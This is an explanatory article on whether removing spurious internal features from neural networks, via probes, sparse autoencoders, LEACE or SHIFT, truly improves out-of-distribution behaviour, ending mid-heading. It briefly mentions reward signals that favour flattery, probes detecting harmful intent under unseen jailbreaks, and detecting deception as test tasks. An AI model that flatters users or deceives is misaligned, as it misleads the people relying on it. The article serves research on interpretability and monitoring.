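# Validating claims that removing spurious internal features improves out-of-distribution behavior

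## What does it mean to remove a spurious internal feature, and what has to be validated?

Neural networks often pick up spurious features, which are properties that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task, so they may stop predicting it elsewhere. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, try to fix this directly. They find the part of the network's internal activity that tracks the property, remove it, and report that the network then does better on data unlike its training data. That conclusion involves several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

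A study of pneumonia detection shows the problem that removing spurious features is meant to solve. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On held-out images from these two hospitals, its AUC was 0.931. The AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On images from Indiana University's hospitals, which were not used in training, the AUC was 0.815.

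A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital can't help rank patients, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the 0.931 therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart. But this doesn't show that the hospital signal hurt the network in Indiana. Networks trained on a single hospital scored no higher there (0.756 and 0.725), and the drop from 0.931 may mostly reflect how inflated that score was.

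### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An internal feature is a direction in that space, or a single unit, that tracks some property of the input. If an X-ray shows a chest drain, for example, the internal feature is the direction or unit that tracks the drain, rather than the drain itself. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and say that further evidence is needed to establish what it means to humans.

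A probe is a simple tool for finding such a trace. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the property from them. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* did this with disease classifiers, training a new output layer on each frozen network to predict attributes such as race. A linear probe's weights give a direction. Subtracting the average activation without the property from the average with it is simpler and also gives a direction. Both methods require a property named in advance and labeled examples of it.

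Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid that requirement. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a latent, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active on this input. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalizes both a large error and a large total activation, so most of the fᵢ are zero on any one input. People then name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on a chest X-ray model. Some latents responded to drains crossing the lung, others to ECG leads or to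 text at the edge of the image. Editing the latents cannot remove anything spurious in ε, which held 1–15% of the variance in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used.

### Ways of removing a feature

Ablation is the bluntest way to remove a feature. The researcher sets the feature's value, fᵢ(x), to zero or to its average over a dataset, and lets the rest of the network compute from the altered activation. Marks and colleagues ablated gender-related latents in a profession classifier, using a method they call SHIFT.

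Projection works on a direction v of length one and needs no SAE. It replaces x with x − ⟨x, v⟩v, which removes the component of x along v. One pass is often not enough, because a new probe may find the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), described in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024), therefore repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. Least-squares concept erasure, the method of *LEACE* (2023), takes only one step. It gives inputs with and without the property the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal.

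A third approach changes the training so that the property never becomes readable. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the property from the activations, while the main network learns to make those predictions fail. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) note in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that later work judged these methods unsuccessful at removing concepts, and the opposing objectives make training unstable. Fel and colleagues require only that the output not depend on the property, which may stay readable. They add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the output's sensitivity to changes along the feature's direction. A résumé screener could still represent an applicant's gender, but replacing that value with another applicant's should not change the score.

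With language models, developers can also correct the training signal instead of deleting a feature from the finished model. The model is trained to earn a reward r, which may favor a trait, such as flattery, that nobody meant to encourage. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) replaces r with r′ = r − λs, where s is a probe's or latent's estimate of how strongly the response shows the trait and λ sets the strength of the correction. The paper reports similar effects from dropping training examples that the trait explains, or from prompting or steering the model toward the trait during training, so that it has less of the trait to learn from the reward.

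### Five links in the claim

"Removing this spurious feature improved out-of-distribution behavior" contains five statements:

1. The model uses the feature to produce its output.
2. The feature is spurious for the task.
3. The intervention removes the feature and little else.
4. The model's behavior improves in a new setting.
5. The removal caused the improvement.

A probe that can read a feature from a model's activations is poor evidence that the model uses that feature. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, pointed out that a disease model may encode race or sex and that it was unclear how to establish whether it uses them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the difference for 24 patient attributes,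 ten X-ray findings and six models. Probes read sex from the activations with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing its linear trace lowered the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. Probes read heart failure less well, at 0.774, but removing its trace caused the largest drop, 0.018. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so these drops show how much a classifier needs the trace, which may be less than the original classifier relied on it.

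Activations can also affect a model's output even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but the same replacement had no effect. It is therefore natural to test a feature by intervening on it and measuring the output, an approach that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces to "amnesic probing", which deletes what a probe has found and measures the behavior afterwards. By the standards of Joshi and colleagues, such an experiment shows that intervening at that location changes the behavior under the tested conditions, but not whether the effect carries over to other inputs.

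Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so measuring activations cannot settle it. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so the drain follows from the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, and the images without drains include the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The drain is clearly spurious for this task, but signs of heart failure are harder to classify. Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, so a model that uses signs of it to detect either condition may be using good evidence.

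*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) recounts the case of a hip-fracture network that used both legitimate and spurious cues. Its AUROC was 0.78 on ordinary test images and fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain. Matching on scanner type and other hospital variables as well lowered it to 0.52, close to guessing. A doctor would also consider age and a recent fall, but nobody would defend using the scanner type. Someone has to decide which cues are spurious, and Fel and colleagues used a language model to score 120 latents for how spurious they looked.

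Removal can leave some of the targeted feature behind or delete information the task needs. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear traces of sex and race, a small nonlinear network could still predict them with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE in the middle of a bird classifier to erase the background, the score of a new linear probe fell to 0.59 at that layer, while that of a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again because the layers in between had made the remaining information linear again. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the first step of INLP deletes the feature the task needs and leaves the targeted one untouched.

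When the property and the label are associated, there is a conflict that no better algorithm of this type can avoid. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove it, and a short argument shows why. Take chest tubes and pneumothorax. Suppose an eraser works so well that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the average activation is the same with or without a tube. Call these averages m₁ for the sick and m₀ for the healthy. If a share π₁ of the patients with tubes are sick, their overall average is m₀ + π₁(m₁ − m₀). For patients without tubes it is m₀ + π₀(m₁ − m₀). LEACE makes the two overall averages equal, so

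(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀) = 0

Suppose an eraser gives X-rays with and without a tube the same average representation, and also makes the tube linearly unreadable among patients with the same diagnosis. Tubes are more common among the sick, so both conditions can hold only if sick and healthy patients have the same average representation too. No linear classifier could then detect the disease. An eraser that equalizes the overall averages and keeps any linear disease signal must therefore leave the tube readable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues found that the tube remained readable in this way in hospital X-rays after they applied LEACE.

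Accuracy can rise after a removal for reasons unrelated to the feature, since editing a network disturbs it in other ways. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two controls to check for this. One suppresses a random latent, and the other passes the activations through the SAE with nothing suppressed, because the imperfect reconstruction alone can change the output. Tuning may also explain the gain. Fel and colleagues chose every setting of their X-ray experiment by its results on a validation set with equal numbers of patients for each combination of drain and disease. That gives the method information about the shift it will face, so a comparison means little unless competing methods are tuned with the same information.

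### What counts as a new setting

Medical statisticians have the most practice testing the remaining link, improvement in a new setting. They study clinical prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone. Very few prediction models reach routine use, and Collins and colleagues give the lack of a fair evaluation as one of the main reasons.

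Internal validation tests a model on the population used to develop it, through holding out part of the data, cross-validation (each part takes a turn as the test set) or bootstrapping (repeated resampling). External validation tests it on new patients from another place, a later time or a different kind of setting. The pneumonia network's 0.931 was an internal result, and its 0.815 in Indiana was an external one.

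Most tests of feature removal fall between the two. They use a constructed shift, a test set made by resampling or editing the development data. Fel and colleagues trained their pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every sick patient had a drain and no healthy patient did. They tested it on 100 other patients from the same dataset, 25 for each of the four combinations of drain and disease. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Ordinary training reached 33.3% and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Several versions of their penalty matched or beat the balanced figure. With only 25 patients in a group, each patient changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points. The larger limitation is that only the link between drain and disease changed, whereas at another hospital the scanners, patients and labeling habits would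 all differ at once.

Resampling isolates a cause very well, though. Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This is much better evidence that the hospital signal does harm than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815. The Indiana estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.552 to 0.730, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

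"Better" also has to be defined, since it can mean better discrimination or better calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people with the condition above people without it. It is measured with the c-statistic, which for yes/no outcomes is the AUROC. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If 100 patients are given a 20% risk, about 20 should have the disease. A model can have one without the other. Pedersen and colleagues trained probes on MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text, and the final probe detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.839, but its probabilities were badly overconfident.

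Medicine is a useful guide because its researchers routinely test models on patients from other places and years. Van Calster and colleagues cite, among other examples, a covid-19 mortality model tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries and a set of kidney-injury models built on admissions from 2003 and tracked through 2012. They expect performance to vary because patients and measurements differ and change over time, and they regard a single external study as a snapshot of one place and period. A clinical validation can test one model at several hospitals, but a claim about feature removal concerns the difference between an edited model and the original, so both have to be run on the same new cases.

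## What did removing gender features from a classifier show, and do simpler methods do as well?

Marks and colleagues used SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to ablate gender-related latents in a profession classifier, an experiment that later work on spurious latents often revisits. The classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on biographies where gender no longer predicted profession. Other researchers have since got equally good results by deleting words such as "she" and "Mr." from the text.

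### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Most methods for dealing with a spurious feature need some labeled examples in which it points to the wrong answer. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that works without such examples, because sometimes none exist. If every X-ray of a sick patient comes from one hospital and every X-ray of a healthy patient from another, the data contains no X-ray in which the hospital points to the wrong diagnosis.

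They built a case like this from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set held only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. They left the language model unchanged, averaged its second-to-last-layer activations over all the words of each biography, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

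The classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time. Its answer matched the person's gender (professor for a man, nurse for a woman) 87.4% of the time. Together these two figures give its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of people. Let p be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and q the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For a male professor, the right answer also matches his gender. For a female professor, the right answer goes against hers. So

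(p + q) / 2 = 61.9%

(p + 100% − q) / 2 = 87.4%

which gives p = 99.3% and q = 24.5%. The classifier was almost perfect on the kinds of people in its training data, and much worse than a coin flip on the others.

### How SHIFT finds the features to remove

SHIFT starts by measuring how much the classifier relies on each latent. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the model's word embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) before the model has processed any context. They also trained SAEs on the outputs of the components in every layer. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. For a latent with activation a on a biography x, they defined the indirect effect as

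IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here m(x) = −log C(y | x), where C(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct profession y. This loss is small when the classifier is confident and right. do(a = 0) means ablating the latent. A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the latent.

Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they estimated each effect from the slope of the loss. Setting a latent's activation a to zero changes the loss m by about −a · ∂m/∂a. If the activation is 2 and the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.2. The slope can change between 2 and 0, so they measured it at ten points in that range. They added up each latent's effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the 67 latents whose average effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction.

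Gender latents and profession latents both lower the loss on the training set, so this ranking doesn't separate them, and a person has to inspect them. Marks and colleagues looked at the passages that activated each latent most strongly and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. Many latents detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it as irrelevant. They kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant and set those to zero.

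In an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, with the latents still ablated.

### What the ablation achieved

The table gives Marks and colleagues' results on the balanced set, in percent. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time.

| Method | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
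| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as the oracle, a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining helped even though it used the same biased data as the original training. If gender had still been easy to read from the activations, the retrained classifier would probably have gone back to using it, but its answers matched gender slightly less often than before retraining.

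However, the same arithmetic as before shows that SHIFT without retraining lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.3% to 92.5%, while raising it on female professors and male nurses from 24.5% to 84.5%. A developer who tested only on held-out data of the original kind would have concluded that SHIFT damaged the classifier.

The concept bottleneck is the only alternative in the table that needs neither an SAE nor balanced labels. The researchers chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and represented each biography by the similarity between its average activation and each keyword's activation. A linear classifier took only those 20 numbers as input. This simple method recovered most of the gain in average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was eight points below SHIFT's.

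Marks and colleagues also meant to run SHIFT on single neurons, but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons responded to. Machine learning researchers who rated influential units for this task gave latents an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and neurons 36.0. Marks and colleagues then gave the neuron method an unfair advantage by using the balanced labels to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating those still worked much less well than SHIFT. Human judgment was at least as good as the labels for choosing latents here. When they picked 55 latents by the same rule, average accuracy equaled SHIFT's, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower.

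These results come from a constructed shift. Marks and colleagues drew both the training set and the balanced set from Bias in Bios, so only the link between gender and profession changed. They had also designed the training set around gender, so they knew gender was the problem when they judged the latents, although the method doesn't require that knowledge.

### Deleting the words instead

Researchers who reran the experiment in 2025 concluded that Bias in Bios is too simple to validate a method like SHIFT. They first split the 55 latents into two sets. Ten belong to the SAE on the word embeddings, which carry no context, so these latents can do little more than recognize particular words. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Either set alone recovers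 most of the gain in average accuracy, but worst-group accuracy depends much more on the ten embedding latents.

Next, without using SAEs, they removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and trained a new linear classifier on the biased training set. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, marginally better than SHIFT with retraining, which reached 93.1% and 89.0%.

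However, the comparison depends on the layer. With activations from layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, a little below SHIFT without retraining and well below SHIFT with it. SHIFT with retraining is the fairer comparison, since word deletion also involves training a classifier on the cleaned input. If the researchers picked layer 1 for its score on the balanced set, they used information that SHIFT is supposed to do without. I therefore read the result as a tie under conditions that favor word deletion, rather than a clear win for it.

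Still, the layer 1 result shows that the task is easy. With a different language model, the same researchers trained a classifier directly on the word embeddings. After word deletion it reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on balanced data with all the words left in, though the higher figure comes from a single training run. Averaging embeddings discards word order, so a classifier can tell nurses from professors just by which words appear. On such a task, editing the model's internal features is unlikely to show an advantage over editing the text.

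One commenter on the re-analysis accepted that word deletion can match SHIFT here, and questioned whether SHIFT would do better on the many spurious cues that don't correspond to a list of words. Word deletion would fail on those cues. SHIFT might not, but only if it works for the reason its inventors had in mind. If it works on Bias in Bios only because ablating the latents amounts to deleting gendered words, it should fail in the same places as word deletion. The 84% from the 45 latents beyond the embeddings is weak evidence against this, since a latent in a later layer can also respond to a single word. Running both methods on tasks where the cue isn't a matter of vocabulary would test this. The re-analysis suggests detecting deception, or making reward models (which score a language model's answers during training) less favorable to flattery.

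### Finding a cue that nobody had noticed

The commenter did credit SHIFT with one advantage over deleting words, which requires knowing what cue to look for. Reading through latents can expose a cue that nobody had suspected.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were training probes to detect harmful requests, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the latents that best separated the two responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text. A single latent that responded mainly to periods and other punctuation achieved an AUC of 0.82 on it. The AI texts more often ended in a period, and the human texts in a space.

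But an ordinary probe can reveal such cues too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a logistic regression probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it again responded most strongly to punctuation. They already knew about the cue by then, which made it easier to recognize. An SAE also has the advantage of splitting the evidence into many latents that a person can inspect one by one, while a probe combines it all into one direction. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with probes alone, without reading the data.

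Researchers who discover a cue can fix the data instead of ablating the cue. Smith and colleagues fixed the formatting of their datasets and trained on the cleaned data, which helped their ordinary probes as much as their SAE-based ones.

### Later removals, in text and in images

SHIFT can only remove features that the SAE has latents for. When Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cut the SAEs for the same task from 32,768 latents to 4,096 in *Decoding Dark Matter*, accuracy after ablation fell to 80.5% and worst-group accuracy to 48.6%. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy only to 57.1%.

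They also tried the opposite, fine-tuning the full SAEs on 8 million tokens of text that resembled five sample biographies. Worst-group accuracy without retraining was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the general-purpose SAEs. Part of that gain may come from a different way of choosing which latents to ablate. Muhamed and colleagues used labels from balanced data, whereas their figures for the general-purpose SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgment. After retraining, the difference shrank to half a point.

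Other researchers automated SHIFT and turned it into a benchmark for SAEs, first in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) and then in *SAEBench* (2025).

In image models, the gains from removing latents have been smaller. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. One task was to classify celebrities' gender, with blond hair as the spurious cue. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in artificial images that place each bird on a water or land background. The researchers compared each latent's average activation on images with and without the cue, and zeroed the latents whose difference exceeded a threshold chosen on a validation set. Unlike SHIFT, this method requires labels for the cue.

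On the celebrity images, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. On the birds it rose from 22.43% to 24.61%, so the model still got about three quarters of the worst group wrong. Ablating neurons by the same procedure raised the celebrity figure to at most 78.89% and left the bird figure unchanged. SAEs therefore did better, but the improvements are slight. The worst-group figures for the celebrities are all consistent with a group of 180 images, which would make the gain six more correct answers. That gain is also the best result from twelve layers. When Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to four points, worst-group accuracy reached 86.67% for the celebrities and 36.6% for the birds.

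Their experiment on misleading text comes closer to external validation. Writing "tiger" on a photo of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues added such text to ordinary images, found 495 latents that responded to it, and suppressed them. They then tested the model on three datasets of such attacks that other researchers had built. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 percentage points. So the benefit carried over to images from other sources, at least for this kind of cue.

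A simpler defense did about as well. It inserts one learned token before the class name in the text description and leaves the image model unchanged. Its accuracies on the three datasets were 0.73, 0.66 and 0.83. Combining it with the ablation gave 0.73, 0.67 and 0.88, so adding the ablation helped mainly on the third dataset.

### Do SAE latents carry over to new data better than ordinary probes?

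SHIFT assumes that latents separate real evidence from spurious cues. If they do, a classifier built on a few relevant latents should generalize to new data better than an ordinary probe, which can use everything in the activations. Several teams have tested this since 2024, and ordinary probes have usually done better.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and tested them on eight tasks with shifted data. Depending on the task, they changed the language of the text, altered the spelling of names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally did better on the raw activations than on SAE latents.

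Smith and colleagues found a similar result. Their shifted test set came from other datasets and included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe for harmful intent still had an AUROC of about 0.999 on this set. Probes on around 20 latents did nearly as well on familiar data but noticeably worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had expected.

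The evidence is somewhat mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares how well latents and probes predict whether a question can be answered. On familiar data, the best latents had an accuracy of around 0.8 and the probes 0.9. On one new dataset a few latents matched the probe, and on another a few did well where the probe did badly. But only some of the top latents generalized this well, so picking a good one would require labeled examples from the new setting.

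Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes do poorly on shifted data because they rely on spurious latents, by pruning those latents on three of their shifted tasks. They took the eight latents that best separated the classes, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and by 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses the shift had caused, so spurious latents weren't the main reason the probes did poorly on shifted data.

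A latent can be relevant to the task and still fail in a new setting. One of the three tasks was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A person following SHIFT would keep this latent because it isn't spurious, and the classifier would still fail on French text.

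SAEs also lose information that matters more under a distribution shift. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the shifted set. Testing only on familiar data would have made the reconstruction look nearly harmless.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, looked for the cause in artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. They withheld certain combinations of concepts from training and tested on those. For example, if concept A appears only alongside concept B during training, a classifier can learn to detect A through B and then fail when A appears with C instead. Latents gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size they tried. The main problem was that many of the directions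 the SAEs had learned pointed far from the true concepts. This would mean that zeroing a latent to remove a concept also deletes some other information and leaves some of the concept behind.

Ordinary probes also struggled with the new combinations. With up to 500 concepts, their accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for an older technique that learns a dictionary and then solves for the active concepts in each input separately. With more concepts, that technique was less accurate than the probes. When it was given the true dictionary, its accuracy stayed at about 0.97 regardless of the number of concepts, so better dictionaries could in principle solve the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran the methods on real language models, including on Bias in Bios, but only with ordinary test data. They note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

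Better training has slightly narrowed the gap between SAE probes and probes on raw activations. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with a neutral filler, so that words that usually occur together did so less reliably. On the eight shifted tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, this raised the average AUC of SAE probes by 1.48% for one small language model and 2.4% for another. Probes on the raw activations still scored higher for both models.

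## Can benchmark scores for feature removal be trusted?

In the SHIFT experiment, people read through latents and decided which ones to remove. That is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* introduced two automatic tests based on SHIFT. Both became part of *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs. Chanin, who helped develop SAEBench, audited both tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) and advised researchers to stop using them.

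### Turning SHIFT into a score

The first test, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), begins like SHIFT, with a linear probe that learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. A second probe learns to predict gender, which is the spurious label. SCR uses the gender probe to rank each latent by the size of

(d · P)(a₁ − a₀)

Here d is the latent's direction, P holds the gender probe's weights, and a₁ and a₀ are the latent's average activations for the two genders. A latent ranks high if it contributes strongly to the gender probe's answer and is much more active for one gender than the other. SCR sets the top N latents to zero and measures how well the biased probe now names the profession on balanced data. The score is

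(accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − biased accuracy)

A score of 0 means that the ablation didn't help, and 1 means that it did as well as the oracle, the probe trained on balanced data. With the accuracies from the SHIFT experiment, the calculation is

(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86

This is an illustration, not a published SCR score. SHIFT removed 55 latents that people picked from many SAEs, whereas SCR automatically picks N latents from a single SAE. Actual SCR scores are usually much lower. One of the standard SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, averages 0.174 with N = 10 and 0.349 with N = 50.

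The score doesn't reflect some things that matter for a removal claim. The 55 latents that Marks and colleagues chose with balanced labels would also score 0.86, despite doing 13 points worse than SHIFT on the worst group. The amount that each percentage point of accuracy adds to the score also depends on how biased the original probe was. One point adds 0.032 in the example above, but it would add 0.125 if the biased probe had started at 85%.

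SAEBench runs SCR on eight tasks from only two datasets. Four tasks use pairs of professions from Bias in Bios, with gender as the spurious cue. The other four use pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue. Half of the tasks come from Bias in Bios, which the word-deletion re-analysis, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, judged too simple.

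The second test, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), doesn't need a spurious correlation. It uses one probe for each of several classes, such as five professions, and ablates the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in that class's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.08. A high score means the SAE keeps the classes in separate latents.

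### How much do scores change when nothing else does?

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Any difference between those runs is noise from the test itself, called reseed noise. At N = 10, SCR averaged 0.174, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

From this he calculated the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score. For a 95% test with a known standard deviation, the multiplier would be 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate, so he used 2.78. The result is

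2.78 × √2 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031

If two SAEs score 0.17 and 0.19, the gap may therefore be nothing but noise. By the same formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 0.018. (The audit's own rounded figure would make it 0.013, but that doesn't follow from the formula.)

TPP is much noisier. With N = 10, its mean score was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference, about 0.04, is larger than the score itself. A probing test that covers 113 datasets was less noisy, with a smallest reliable difference of 0.008 on a score of 0.80.

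Comparisons of SAE training methods have a second source of noise, because the same method produces a different SAE each time. Chanin trained four slight variants of one SAE design, using three random seeds for each. With N = 10, the choice of variant explained only 9% of the variance in SCR scores. The rest came from the training seed and from fluctuations during training. A different variant scored highest for each seed, but that would happen 38% of the time even if the highest scorer were random.

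SCR is better at telling SAEs apart when they are very different. Across four SAEs that differed in architecture or in how many latents were active at once, the spread in scores was 3.5 to 3.9 times the fluctuation between checkpoints for N up to 20.

### Why do scores fall as an SAE trains?

Chanin trained those four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. He expected a good test to give higher scores as training went on, and most of the other tests did. But SCR scores fell for all four SAEs with N = 500. With N = 10, they fell for two, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

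By contrast, the 2024 paper that introduced SCR reported that scores rose during training, and offered this as evidence that the test worked. Both results are probably right. The earlier check followed SAEs from before training to around 200 million tokens, and scores had reached 85% of their final value after the first 20 million. Chanin's trend lines leave out the first 100 million tokens. Together the results suggest that scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline.

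Chanin writes that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. This goes too far, because SCR can at least distinguish a working SAE from a useless one. When he scored an SAE with random weights on some of the SCR tasks, with N = 10, it got −0.002, while the trained SAE got 0.208.

A falling SCR score might be correct, because gender may become harder to remove as training continues. Nothing in an SAE's training objective requires it to keep gender in one place, so one broad gender latent may split into several narrow ones. Ablating ten latents would then remove less of the gender information. *SAEBench* suggests that such splitting is why larger SAEs of most designs get lower SCR scores. The training curves alone can't show whether a score falls because of the SAE or because of a flaw in the test.

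### Do better SAEs get higher scores?

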